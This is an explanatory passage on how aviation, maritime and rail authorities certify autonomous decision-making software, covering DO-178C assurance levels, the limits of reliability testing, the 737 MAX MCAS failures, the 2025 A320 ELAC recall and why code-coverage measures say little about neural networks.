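# How regulators certify autonomous decision-making software in aircraft, ships and trains

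## What certifying a vehicle's software means

Certification is a formal finding by a public authority, or a body acting for one, that a design or operation meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft, ships and trains generally need certification before they enter commercial service. Software now does much of their steering, braking and collision avoidance, so a growing share of the evidence for certification concerns software. The hardest cases involve autonomous decision-making software, which chooses and carries out actions affecting the vehicle's motion without a person approving each one. A familiar example is the computer that starts, drives and stops a driverless metro train.

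Authorities usually approve software as part of the vehicle or equipment that contains it, because the harm a program can do depends on what it controls. An error that annoys the crew of one aircraft could destroy another if the same code moves its control surfaces.

### Who approves what

The central document for a civil aircraft is the type certificate, which approves a design from which a manufacturer may build many copies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues it in the European Union. The American procedure, set out in the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, requires the manufacturer to show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify in writing that it has complied. The FAA then examines the design and completes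 its own tests and inspections. It must find that the product meets the requirements, or makes up for any shortfall with something equally safe, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, a type certificate includes the operating limitations as well as the design, so the approval applies only within those limitations. When the existing rules do not adequately address a novel design feature, the FAA writes special conditions that must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the rules. A sufficiently extensive change to the design requires a new type certificate, and an applicant may not alter an aircraft between showing that it conforms to the design and presenting it for the FAA's tests. These rules suit software that stays as it was when approved much better than software that its maker expects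 to retrain every few months.

The country that registers a ship, called the flag state, is responsible for its safety certificates. No international body certifies ships, but governments agree on common rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, and each flag state puts them into its own law. The most important of these is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Most flag states delegate much of the inspection to a classification society, such as DNV or Lloyd's Register, a technical body that writes its own rules for hulls, machinery and control systems and checks ships against them. An unusual ship therefore needs a flag state willing to certify it and a society able to judge it, and two flag states may reach different decisions about the same design.

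The European Union Agency for Railways authorises rail vehicles that will run in more than one member state. For a vehicle that will stay within one country, the applicant may go to the national safety authority instead. Metros mostly fall outside this regime, and national or local authorities approve them. An independent assessor also has a formal role in rail. This organisation is separate from the design team, and it examines the supplier's safety evidence and reports on whether it is sound. The authority relies heavily on that report.

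### Laws, accepted means and standards

Certification documents vary widely in how binding they are. Regulation 25.1309, the main American rule on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, is law. It requires that any catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. It does not specify how a manufacturer should prove this.

To fill that gap, authorities publish accepted means of compliance, which are methods they will normally accept if an applicant follows them properly. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes such methods for regulation 25.1309. It states that it lacks the force of law and that the FAA will consider other methods. Similarly, EASA's *AMC 20-189* (2022), on the handling of open problem reports, lets applicants use another method if it meets the requirements, ensures an equivalent level of safety and has EASA's approval.

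Committees of engineers write industry standards, and many of those engineers work for the companies that will use them. Two examples are DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, and ARP4754B, which covers the development of whole aircraft systems. Neither has legal force of its own. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) states explicitly that its contents are recommendations, not regulatory requirements. A standard gains weight when an authority recognises it. The FAA names ARP4754 and DO-178 among its acceptable guidelines, and EASA proposed amending its own guidance to take account of a new edition of ARP4754. Manufacturers may use another method, but few want to, because they would have to persuade the authority from scratch that it is acceptable.

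Rules also differ in how much of the design they dictate. A prescriptive rule requires a specific feature. SOLAS, for instance, allows no more than two ship lengths or 500 metres of sea ahead of the bow, whichever is less, to be hidden from the conning position on the bridge. A surveyor can check that by measuring a drawing, but the rule has little meaning for a ship without a bridge. A goal-based rule sets the required result and leaves the means to the designer. Regulation 25.1309 and the IMO's MASS Code for autonomous ships are both largely goal-based. Such rules leave room for new technology, but they make the authority's work harder, because it must judge an argument that the design achieves the result rather than check a measurement.

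### Severity and the one-in-a-billion target

Aviation authorities decide how much proof to demand based on what would happen if a function failed. The FAA grades failure conditions, which are the effects of a fault on the vehicle and its occupants, into five classes. For each class, the table gives the probability that the FAA tolerates and the usual development assurance level (DAL).

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerated probability per flight hour | DAL |
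|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
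| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The last probability, one in a billion flight hours, has a surprisingly rough origin. In the 1960s British regulators needed a standard for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new design ought to do no worse, which gave a ceiling of one systems-related accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody could check a design against that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

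10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that preceded EASA, wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that they assumed the divisor of about 100 "arbitrarily".

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. At the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a given catastrophic condition has roughly a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. With 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have about nine catastrophic events on average. The target limits each condition separately, so the safety of the whole aircraft also depends on how many conditions there are and how far below the limit they fall.

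The FAA does not treat the 10⁻⁹ figure as an accident-rate goal, and it warns that meeting the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With rare exceptions, it also refuses to accept that a single failure could be extremely improbable, whatever the calculation gives. It keeps the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them, with backup systems and engineering judgement alongside the calculations, have proved acceptably safe in service. This is a reasonable defence for conventional airliners but a weaker one for new kinds of vehicle, which have no such record. Even so, EASA plans to apply the same figure to electric vertical take-off aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

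### How severity sets the assurance level

Probabilities of this kind work for parts that wear out. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, fit a second pump, and calculate the chance of losing both. Software does not wear out. Any mistake in a program is there from the first day and takes effect whenever the program receives the inputs that trigger it. The JAA accepted that nobody could feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in software after development and testing.

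Regulators turned instead to development assurance, which is confidence based on how engineers specified, built and checked a system. They demand more rigour when the possible failure condition is worse. The development assurance level (DAL) expresses how much rigour they require, from almost none at DAL E to the most at DAL A. Software approved at any level, including DAL A, has no certified failure rate.

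For example, TCAS II, the version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System used on airliners, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft to determine their range, bearing and altitude. If another aircraft becomes a threat, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

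The applicant first lists the ways this function can go wrong. An advisory may be missing when the crew needs it, may point the wrong way, or may appear when there is no threat. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017) classifies software that gives an incorrect advisory, or fails to give a needed one, as a hazardous failure condition, so the FAA asks for Level B. For incorrect advisories caused by hardware faults, the FAA instead sets a numerical limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour en route and 10⁻⁴ near airports. The two kinds of fault would look identical to the pilots, but the applicant addresses hardware faults with a calculation and software faults with a record of careful work.

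Those hardware limits are much looser than the 10⁻⁷ listed in the table for hazardous conditions. Part of the reason is probably that a faulty advisory can cause the most harm only when another aircraft is close. The FAA lets applicants assume that a potential threat arises once every 200 hours en route and once every 10 hours near airports.

A simpler system, TCAS I, shows pilots where nearby traffic is but recommends no manoeuvre. EASA's *ETSO-C118a* (2018) classes dangerously misleading information from it as only a major failure condition, which normally corresponds to Level C. TCAS II uses similar equipment to detect traffic, but its level is higher because it also tells the crew how to manoeuvre.

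Railways use safety integrity levels (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Rail engineers start with a hazard, such as a train passing the end of its permitted track, and use its severity to decide how often society can tolerate it. That rate determines the level. SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, though for software the level sets how rigorous the work must be rather than a measured failure rate. Shipping has no scale of comparable standing, but the main classification societies sort onboard computer systems into three categories by the consequences of failure.

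### Automation, autonomy and learned logic

An autopilot that holds the altitude a pilot has selected is automation, because a person chooses the action and a machine performs it. Autonomy begins when the software also chooses the action. The distinction has little to do with technical sophistication. TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, has become autonomous in one mode with hardly any change to its decision logic. Ordinarily, TCAS II issues an advisory with the manoeuvre it has selected, and the pilot flies it. The pilots' federation IFALPA notes in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* that EASA has also certified a mode for the Airbus A380 in which the aircraft responds to the advisory automatically. Unless the pilot takes over, software both decides and acts for the half-minute or so that the advisory lasts.

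The case for that step is that pilots often respond incorrectly to resolution advisories. Airbus cites a 2021 Eurocontrol study in which crews reacted correctly to 58.7% of them. In another 29.8%, crews changed course but missed the required target, and in the remaining 11.5% they did nothing or overreacted, sometimes in the opposite direction. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from Europe's air traffic research programme, proposes connecting TCAS to the autopilot to address this.

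The safety analysis also relies on the pilot. Several of the severity classes refer to the crew's workload, so a vehicle without a crew needs other definitions. More importantly, the FAA considers it infeasible at present to quantify crew error, so an applicant may assume that the crew will correct a failure if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. The Eurocontrol figures suggest that this assumption can be optimistic, although they concern responses to traffic rather than to equipment failures. In an autonomous vehicle, the software has to do the pilot's part, and the applicant must produce evidence that it can.

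Autonomous software may consist entirely of rules that people wrote. The TCAS II logic, for example, is publicly specified down to pseudocode, and the FAA requires every manufacturer to implement it exactly, because the units depend on it to coordinate with each other. A reviewer can trace any advisory back to a written rule. Learned logic, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data, and its millions of parameters do not correspond to individual requirements that a reviewer could read.

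Some systems fall between hand-written and learned software. The designers of ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, wrote a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft and assigned a penalty to each outcome. A computer then used the model to calculate the best advisory for each situation, without learning from recorded flights, and stored the results in large tables. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists ACAS Xa among the systems permitted in American airspace, and the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. Regulators have therefore already accepted decisions that no engineer wrote one by one, provided that the final table is fixed and open to inspection.

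### The operational design domain

Every approval assumes certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions for which the designer built a system and the authority approved it. The term comes from self-driving cars, but the idea applies equally to older systems.

TCAS II has such a domain, although the FAA's guidance does not call it one. It can issue a resolution advisory only against an aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude, and it issues none below 1,100 feet above the ground while climbing or 900 feet while descending. An uncrewed ferry's domain might be one sheltered crossing, with limits on wind and waves, a minimum visibility, and a working link to a control centre on shore. A driverless metro's domain might be a single fenced line with platform doors, a known speed limit for every stretch of track, and no other kind of train.

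A narrow domain makes the evidence easier to gather, since the applicant has fewer situations to analyse and test. But a person or system must then detect when the vehicle is about to leave the domain. On the metro, fences and doors largely keep conditions within it. TCAS II measures height with a radio altimeter and withholds the advisory when the aircraft is too low. The task is hardest for the ferry, because fog can come down halfway across. The ferry then needs a safe way to stop, turn back or call for help in conditions outside its approval.

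## How DO-178C builds confidence in aircraft software

Regulators rely on development assurance because testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. DO-178C sets out the evidence that manufacturers provide in place of such a test.

### Why testing cannot establish the failure rate

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). A tester who sees no failures and wants 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour must run the test until a program with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving:

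e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours.

Testing would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel. A single failure during testing would raise the total test time to about 4.7 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examines possible shortcuts for quantifying reliability. One is to track how quickly failures become rarer as engineers remove bugs, and extend the trend. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The bugs that cause failures most often turn up first, and those that remain can cause them very rarely. In some large systems, about a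 third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. This method relies on the versions failing independently. If each version failed on one input in a million, independence would mean that two versions failed together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. A longer experiment could not establish independence for very reliable software either. Butler and Finelli point out that versions with a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour could run for 100 years and most likely never fail together, although that rate is a hundred times too high.

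Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit with a different argument. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours, so the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours to give it an even chance of running for a billion more. An observer who already trusts the program can use a shorter test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that trust. For example, to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program will probably run for a million hours, the observer must have more or less believed it beforehand.

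Littlewood and Strigini argued that a development method's good record is not enough to justify believing that software is extremely reliable. They calculated that if a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the next is still one in twelve. They considered the DO-178 series' reliance on good practice insufficient for this reason. One alternative they discussed was to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, plant designers could not claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to provide separate protection as well.

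### What DO-178C requires

The first DO-178 appeared in 1982, and the American standards body RTCA published the current edition, DO-178C, in December 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* tells applicants who use DO-178C to satisfy every objective for the level assigned to their software. An objective is something the evidence must show, for example that the software's requirements comply with those of the system around it. The table compares the number of objectives in DO-178C with the number in the previous edition, DO-178B. The DO-178B count comes from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, by the computer scientist Rushby (2011).

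| Level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 71 | Statements, decisions and the effect of each condition |
| B | 65 | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | 57 | 62 | Statements |
| D | 28 | 26 | No requirement |

Engineers first plan how to develop the software, verify it, control its versions and assure its quality. They then refine the requirements in steps. For ground spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after touchdown, a simplified system requirement might be that they deploy on landing and never in flight. A high-level software requirement would then state that the software must command deployment when the pilot has armed the spoilers and the wheels are either carrying the aircraft's weight or spinning at landing speed. Low-level requirements add the details a programmer needs, such as the exact speed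 threshold, how often to read each sensor and what to do if a reading is invalid.

Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests, and each piece of code to a requirement. This exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Some requirements first arise during software design and do not trace to any system-level requirement. Safety engineers must examine these separately, because their original analysis could not have covered them.

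Verification combines reviews, analysis and tests. Testers write their tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs. If they worked from the code, they could easily repeat the programmer's misunderstanding and write tests that confirm it. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the check. The higher levels require this independence for more objectives.

Under DO-178C, a team that wants a tool to replace some other check must first qualify the tool by providing evidence that it is dependable enough for that job. The requirements are stricter for tools that produce code, because a faulty compiler can put an error into the software, while a faulty checking program can only miss one. Most teams leave the compiler unqualified and test the machine code it produces. Separate supplements cover newer techniques; DO-333, for example, sets conditions for using formal proof.

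Checking all this evidence takes a lot of labour. The FAA delegates much of the work to designated engineering representatives, who are approved by the FAA but employed by the companies. This creates an obvious conflict of interest. Rushby also gives two arguments for the arrangement: an insider may know the system better than an outside reviewer, and the FAA can have far more people examining the evidence.

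Level A has only two objectives that Level B lacks. One requires the strictest measure of test coverage. The other requires the team to verify separately any machine instructions that the compiler generated without a counterpart in the programmer's code.

### A worked example of test coverage

After running the tests, the team measures how much of the code the tests exercised. Statement coverage means every line has run. Decision coverage means every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the measure for Level A, also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

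The spoiler decision has three conditions:

armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning).

Three true-or-false conditions allow eight combinations. Four are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and the outcome changes, so arming has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for wheel spin. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

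Suppose the programmer reversed the speed comparison, so that the code treats stationary wheels as spinning. The faulty code passes tests 1 and 2, which together satisfy decision coverage, but fails test 3 because it deploys the spoilers when the wheels are still and carry no weight. On an approach with the spoilers armed, this fault would deploy them in the air.

MC/DC can still miss a mistake. If the programmer leaves out the brackets, in many programming languages the expression means (armed AND weight on wheels) OR wheels spinning. The code would deploy the spoilers whenever the wheels spin, even if they are not armed. It still passes all four tests, and those tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. A test with the spoilers unarmed and the wheels spinning would expose the error, and a different set of four tests could have included it.

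MC/DC is most informative when the tests fall short of it. Testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so a gap in coverage shows that the requirements and the code do not match. According to Rushby, MC/DC is meant to ensure that the tests are thorough, that the requirements are detailed enough to have much the same branches as the code, and that there is no code the program can apparently never reach. Such code matters because experience has shown that unforeseen conditions can sometimes cause it to run. A team that replaced MC/DC with another kind of thorough testing might lose the checks on requirements and unreachable code without noticing.

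### From good process to rare failure

The tolerated probability of failure is 100 times lower at Level A than at Level B. Level A requires two more objectives and more independent checking, but DO-178C contains no explicit argument that these additions make failures 100 times rarer.

The FAA funded a NASA project to reconstruct the missing argument. In *Explicate '78* (2018), Holloway and Graydon set it out level by level, starting with Level D. At that level, the software is acceptable if its high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements, the executable code satisfies them, and there is good reason for confidence in both claims. That confidence comes from adequate planning, verification, version control, quality assurance and contact with the authority. Level C adds claims about the low-level requirements and the software architecture, and Level B adds claims about independence.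 Level A extends the claims about independence and about how well the team checked its own verification.

The reconstruction revealed two weaknesses. First, the argument depends on a separate safety process and on system requirements that come from outside DO-178C, so errors in either can go undetected. Second, Holloway and Graydon found it hard to discern the argument's warrants, which are the reasons why evidence supports a conclusion. Without a warrant, an engineer who proposes a substitute for an objective has difficulty showing that it serves the same purpose.

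Rushby proposes a warrant, building on work by Bertolino, Littlewood and Strigini. Call software perfect if it would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. The standard for perfection is what the requirements should have been, whatever the engineers actually wrote down. More checking cannot directly show that failures are rare, but it can make perfection more likely. For a randomly chosen demand on the software,

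P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Aircraft certification takes no numerical credit for testing, which amounts to setting the last term to 1. The development process alone would then have to reduce the chance of any dangerous flaw to about one in a billion, and Rushby does not believe it does. From incidents involving software, he estimates that the failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He also thinks that the extensive testing of whole aircraft plausibly limits the last term to 10⁻³. Dividing the failure rate by this limit suggests that Level A software has about a 10⁻⁴ chance of containing a dangerous flaw.

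This estimate is rough, and Rushby acknowledges that the short version of the argument skips over the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. Even so, a rate of one flawed program in 10,000 would be impressive and hard to confirm. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information would need to see about 10,000 flawless programs in a row, and companies do not publish the internal data needed to count them.

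The service record is the best evidence that the approach works. In 2011, Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service attributed to a software error, though there had been one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. That was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software carried out badly chosen requirements. The record also reflects factors other than DO-178, including the close investigation of accidents and incidents, the similarity of new aircraft to old ones, and the long experience of the companies involved. Rushby worried that outsourcing to firms without that experience would weaken some of these protections.

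Flying hours cannot supply the missing evidence either. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. The record suggests that DO-178 software is very safe, but falls well short of confirming 10⁻⁹ for any particular program.

According to Rushby, incident reports and anecdotal evidence suggest that essentially all flight-software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. If that is right, the DO-178 process is very good at making code match its requirements, and the weak point is the handover from system engineers to software engineers. Holloway and Graydon also found that the argument depends on work done elsewhere at this point.

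### The A320 recall of November 2025

Some faults will get through, so safety also depends on finding and correcting them in service. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 operating as JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the accident-board file reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, by the French investigation bureau BEA, says the dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers help to move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

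On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem affected the L104 version of the ELAC B computer. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring airlines to replace L104 with the earlier L103+ before the next flight, though it allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The FAA followed within hours. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and in December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The work was quick for most aircraft, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour for each of roughly 550 American aircraft.

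The possible consequences were much worse than what happened to flight 1230. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. The FAA adds that this could prevent continued safe flight and landing, the traditional American description of a catastrophic failure condition. The function therefore appears to belong at Level A.

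The exact cause is less certain than the remedy. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In *Single Event Upset*, the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC considers this the most likely trigger. EASA says the susceptibility was "introduced by a software update". The American investigators have called the design of the ELAC software only a possible contributing factor, and their inquiry was still open in May 2026.

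Software often helps protect a computer from the effects of radiation, so a gap in the software can leave the computer vulnerable. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes working on the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of every critical value so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, suspects that L104 added a function that had too little protection of this kind and that the other computers did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. Aviation authorities had published guidance on bit flips years earlier. If the guess is correct, the requirements may have omitted the necessary protection, and the code may have done exactly what they specified.

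The correction took 29 days from the incident to the directive. It worked because the aircraft had a flight recorder, investigators could examine the computers, an earlier version of the software was available, and the authorities could order every operator to act. The FAA has used this power before, in an emergency directive that required all Boeing 777 operators to install upgraded software after one of the aircraft made uncommanded manoeuvres (Aviation Today, 2010).

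An update also weakens the evidence from past flights. Littlewood and Strigini warned that hours flown before a change support the new version only if there is strong reason to believe the change introduced no new fault. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that bugs have led American carriers to put off updates to the 737 Max's flight-management software.

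## What DO-178C cannot show about software that makes decisions

DO-178C provides good evidence that code meets its requirements. That evidence is less useful if the requirements are wrong, cannot be fully written down, or cannot be traced to the code, or if the code keeps changing. Software that makes decisions is more prone to these problems than software that carries out a pilot's commands.

### Wrong requirements: the 737 MAX

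Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier 737 and gave it new engines. In tight, high-speed turns, the new aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling rules, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Flight tests then revealed poor handling near the stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that too.

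MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both times, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

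In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities examined how the aircraft had gained approval. Their main findings on MCAS concern its requirements and the assumptions behind them, not programming errors. Boeing had rated an erroneous activation as hazardous, one class below catastrophic, which meant a limit of 10⁻⁷. It then took credit for a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the system itself could fail a thousand times more often:

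10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The reviewers objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation. A single sensor looks much more acceptable against a target of 10⁻⁴ than against one of 10⁻⁷.

The hazard rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction within one second and react within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees in that time. The reviewers found no study that supported these times, and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Boeing also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct the stabiliser after each. Yet the description of MCAS was dropped from the draft operating manual during certification, so crews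 had little chance of recognising what was happening.

Boeing's failure analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Even if the software had implemented Revision E perfectly, passed every test, and every line of code had been traced to a requirement, the aircraft would have been just as dangerous.

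The rules for modified aircraft made the omission easier. They required Boeing to reassess what it had changed and what the change affected. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but the sensors were neither new nor affected by MCAS, so they fell outside the reassessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that future assessments also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect the changed system.

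### Delegated approval

The FAA had authorised a unit inside Boeing to approve much of the work on its behalf. It initially let the unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

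The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. These employees also had to try to settle difficulties within their unit before involving the FAA's experts. Most aviation authorities delegate such work, and the reviewers held that even extensive delegation can be safe with enough oversight. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. Information about the system had reached it in fragments, through separate documents and separate groups of staff. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

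In fairness to DO-178C, checking system requirements is the job of the safety assessment and of ARP4754A, the predecessor of ARP4754B. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, but the reviewers found many instances where its process fell short. Engineers had also long known the remedies, which were to compare several sensors and limit how far an automatic system can move a control surface.

This reply is convincing for MCAS but less reassuring for autonomous vehicles. Boeing relied largely on the crew to respond to a malfunction. When there is no crew, engineers must write that response into the requirements, so more of the aircraft's safety depends on work that DO-178C takes as given. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, also warned that as systems interact in less foreseeable ways, complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily ensure safety.

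### Learned behaviour and code coverage

Reviewers could read MCAS's requirements and see what was wrong with them. They have much less to read in a neural network, and the coverage measures described earlier do little to help, even when the network is very small.

Its only input, d, is the sideways position of another aircraft in kilometres, positive to the right and negative to the left. Its output is a warning strength from 0 to 1, which should rise as the other aircraft gets closer on either side. The network has three artificial neurons, each of which calculates a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

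R = max(0, d)

L = max(0, −d)

warning = max(0, 1 − R − L)

The program that runs this network is a short loop. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the results, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. The weights are stored separately as data.

Suppose the team runs one test, with d = 0.5. R is 0.5, L is 0 and the warning is 0.5, as intended. The test runs every line of the program, and the check for a negative total is true for L and false for the other two neurons. Since that check has only one condition, the test achieves full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage.

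If training had produced a weight of −5 for L in the last formula instead of −1, the program and its coverage would be the same.

| Position of other aircraft | Warning, intended weights | Warning, faulty weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km to the right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 km to the left | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 km to the left | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The test passes with either set of weights, but the faulty network gives no warning of an aircraft half a kilometre to the left. If a programmer had written separate lines of code for left and right, the same test would have skipped some of them, and the coverage measurement would have shown the gap. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage in larger networks too, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

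A reviewer could still spot the −5 among this network's seven weights and constants, but would have little hope of doing so among millions.

In 2019 SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation. The committee's statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews whether existing standards suit machine learning. Its later summary, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), states that a machine-learning design comes from data rather than from engineers' knowledge of the problem, that people cannot directly understand it, and that its details do not trace back to what the function must do.

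The statement also raised concerns about gaps in training data, which can cause unintended behaviour that is hard to predict or detect with conventional checks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development assurance alone does not give adequate confidence in such systems.

Traceability is one way of gaining confidence in software, and other evidence might serve the same purpose. EASA's approach, learning assurance, relies on evidence about data, training and performance. The FAA has agreed on a method for one neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and was developed by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, documented the training data and process, and supplied test results.

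This was a deliberately easy case. The function is Level D, the pilot can ignore its advice, and the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins could presumably use that algorithm to find the right answer for any test input.

### Tasks without a complete specification

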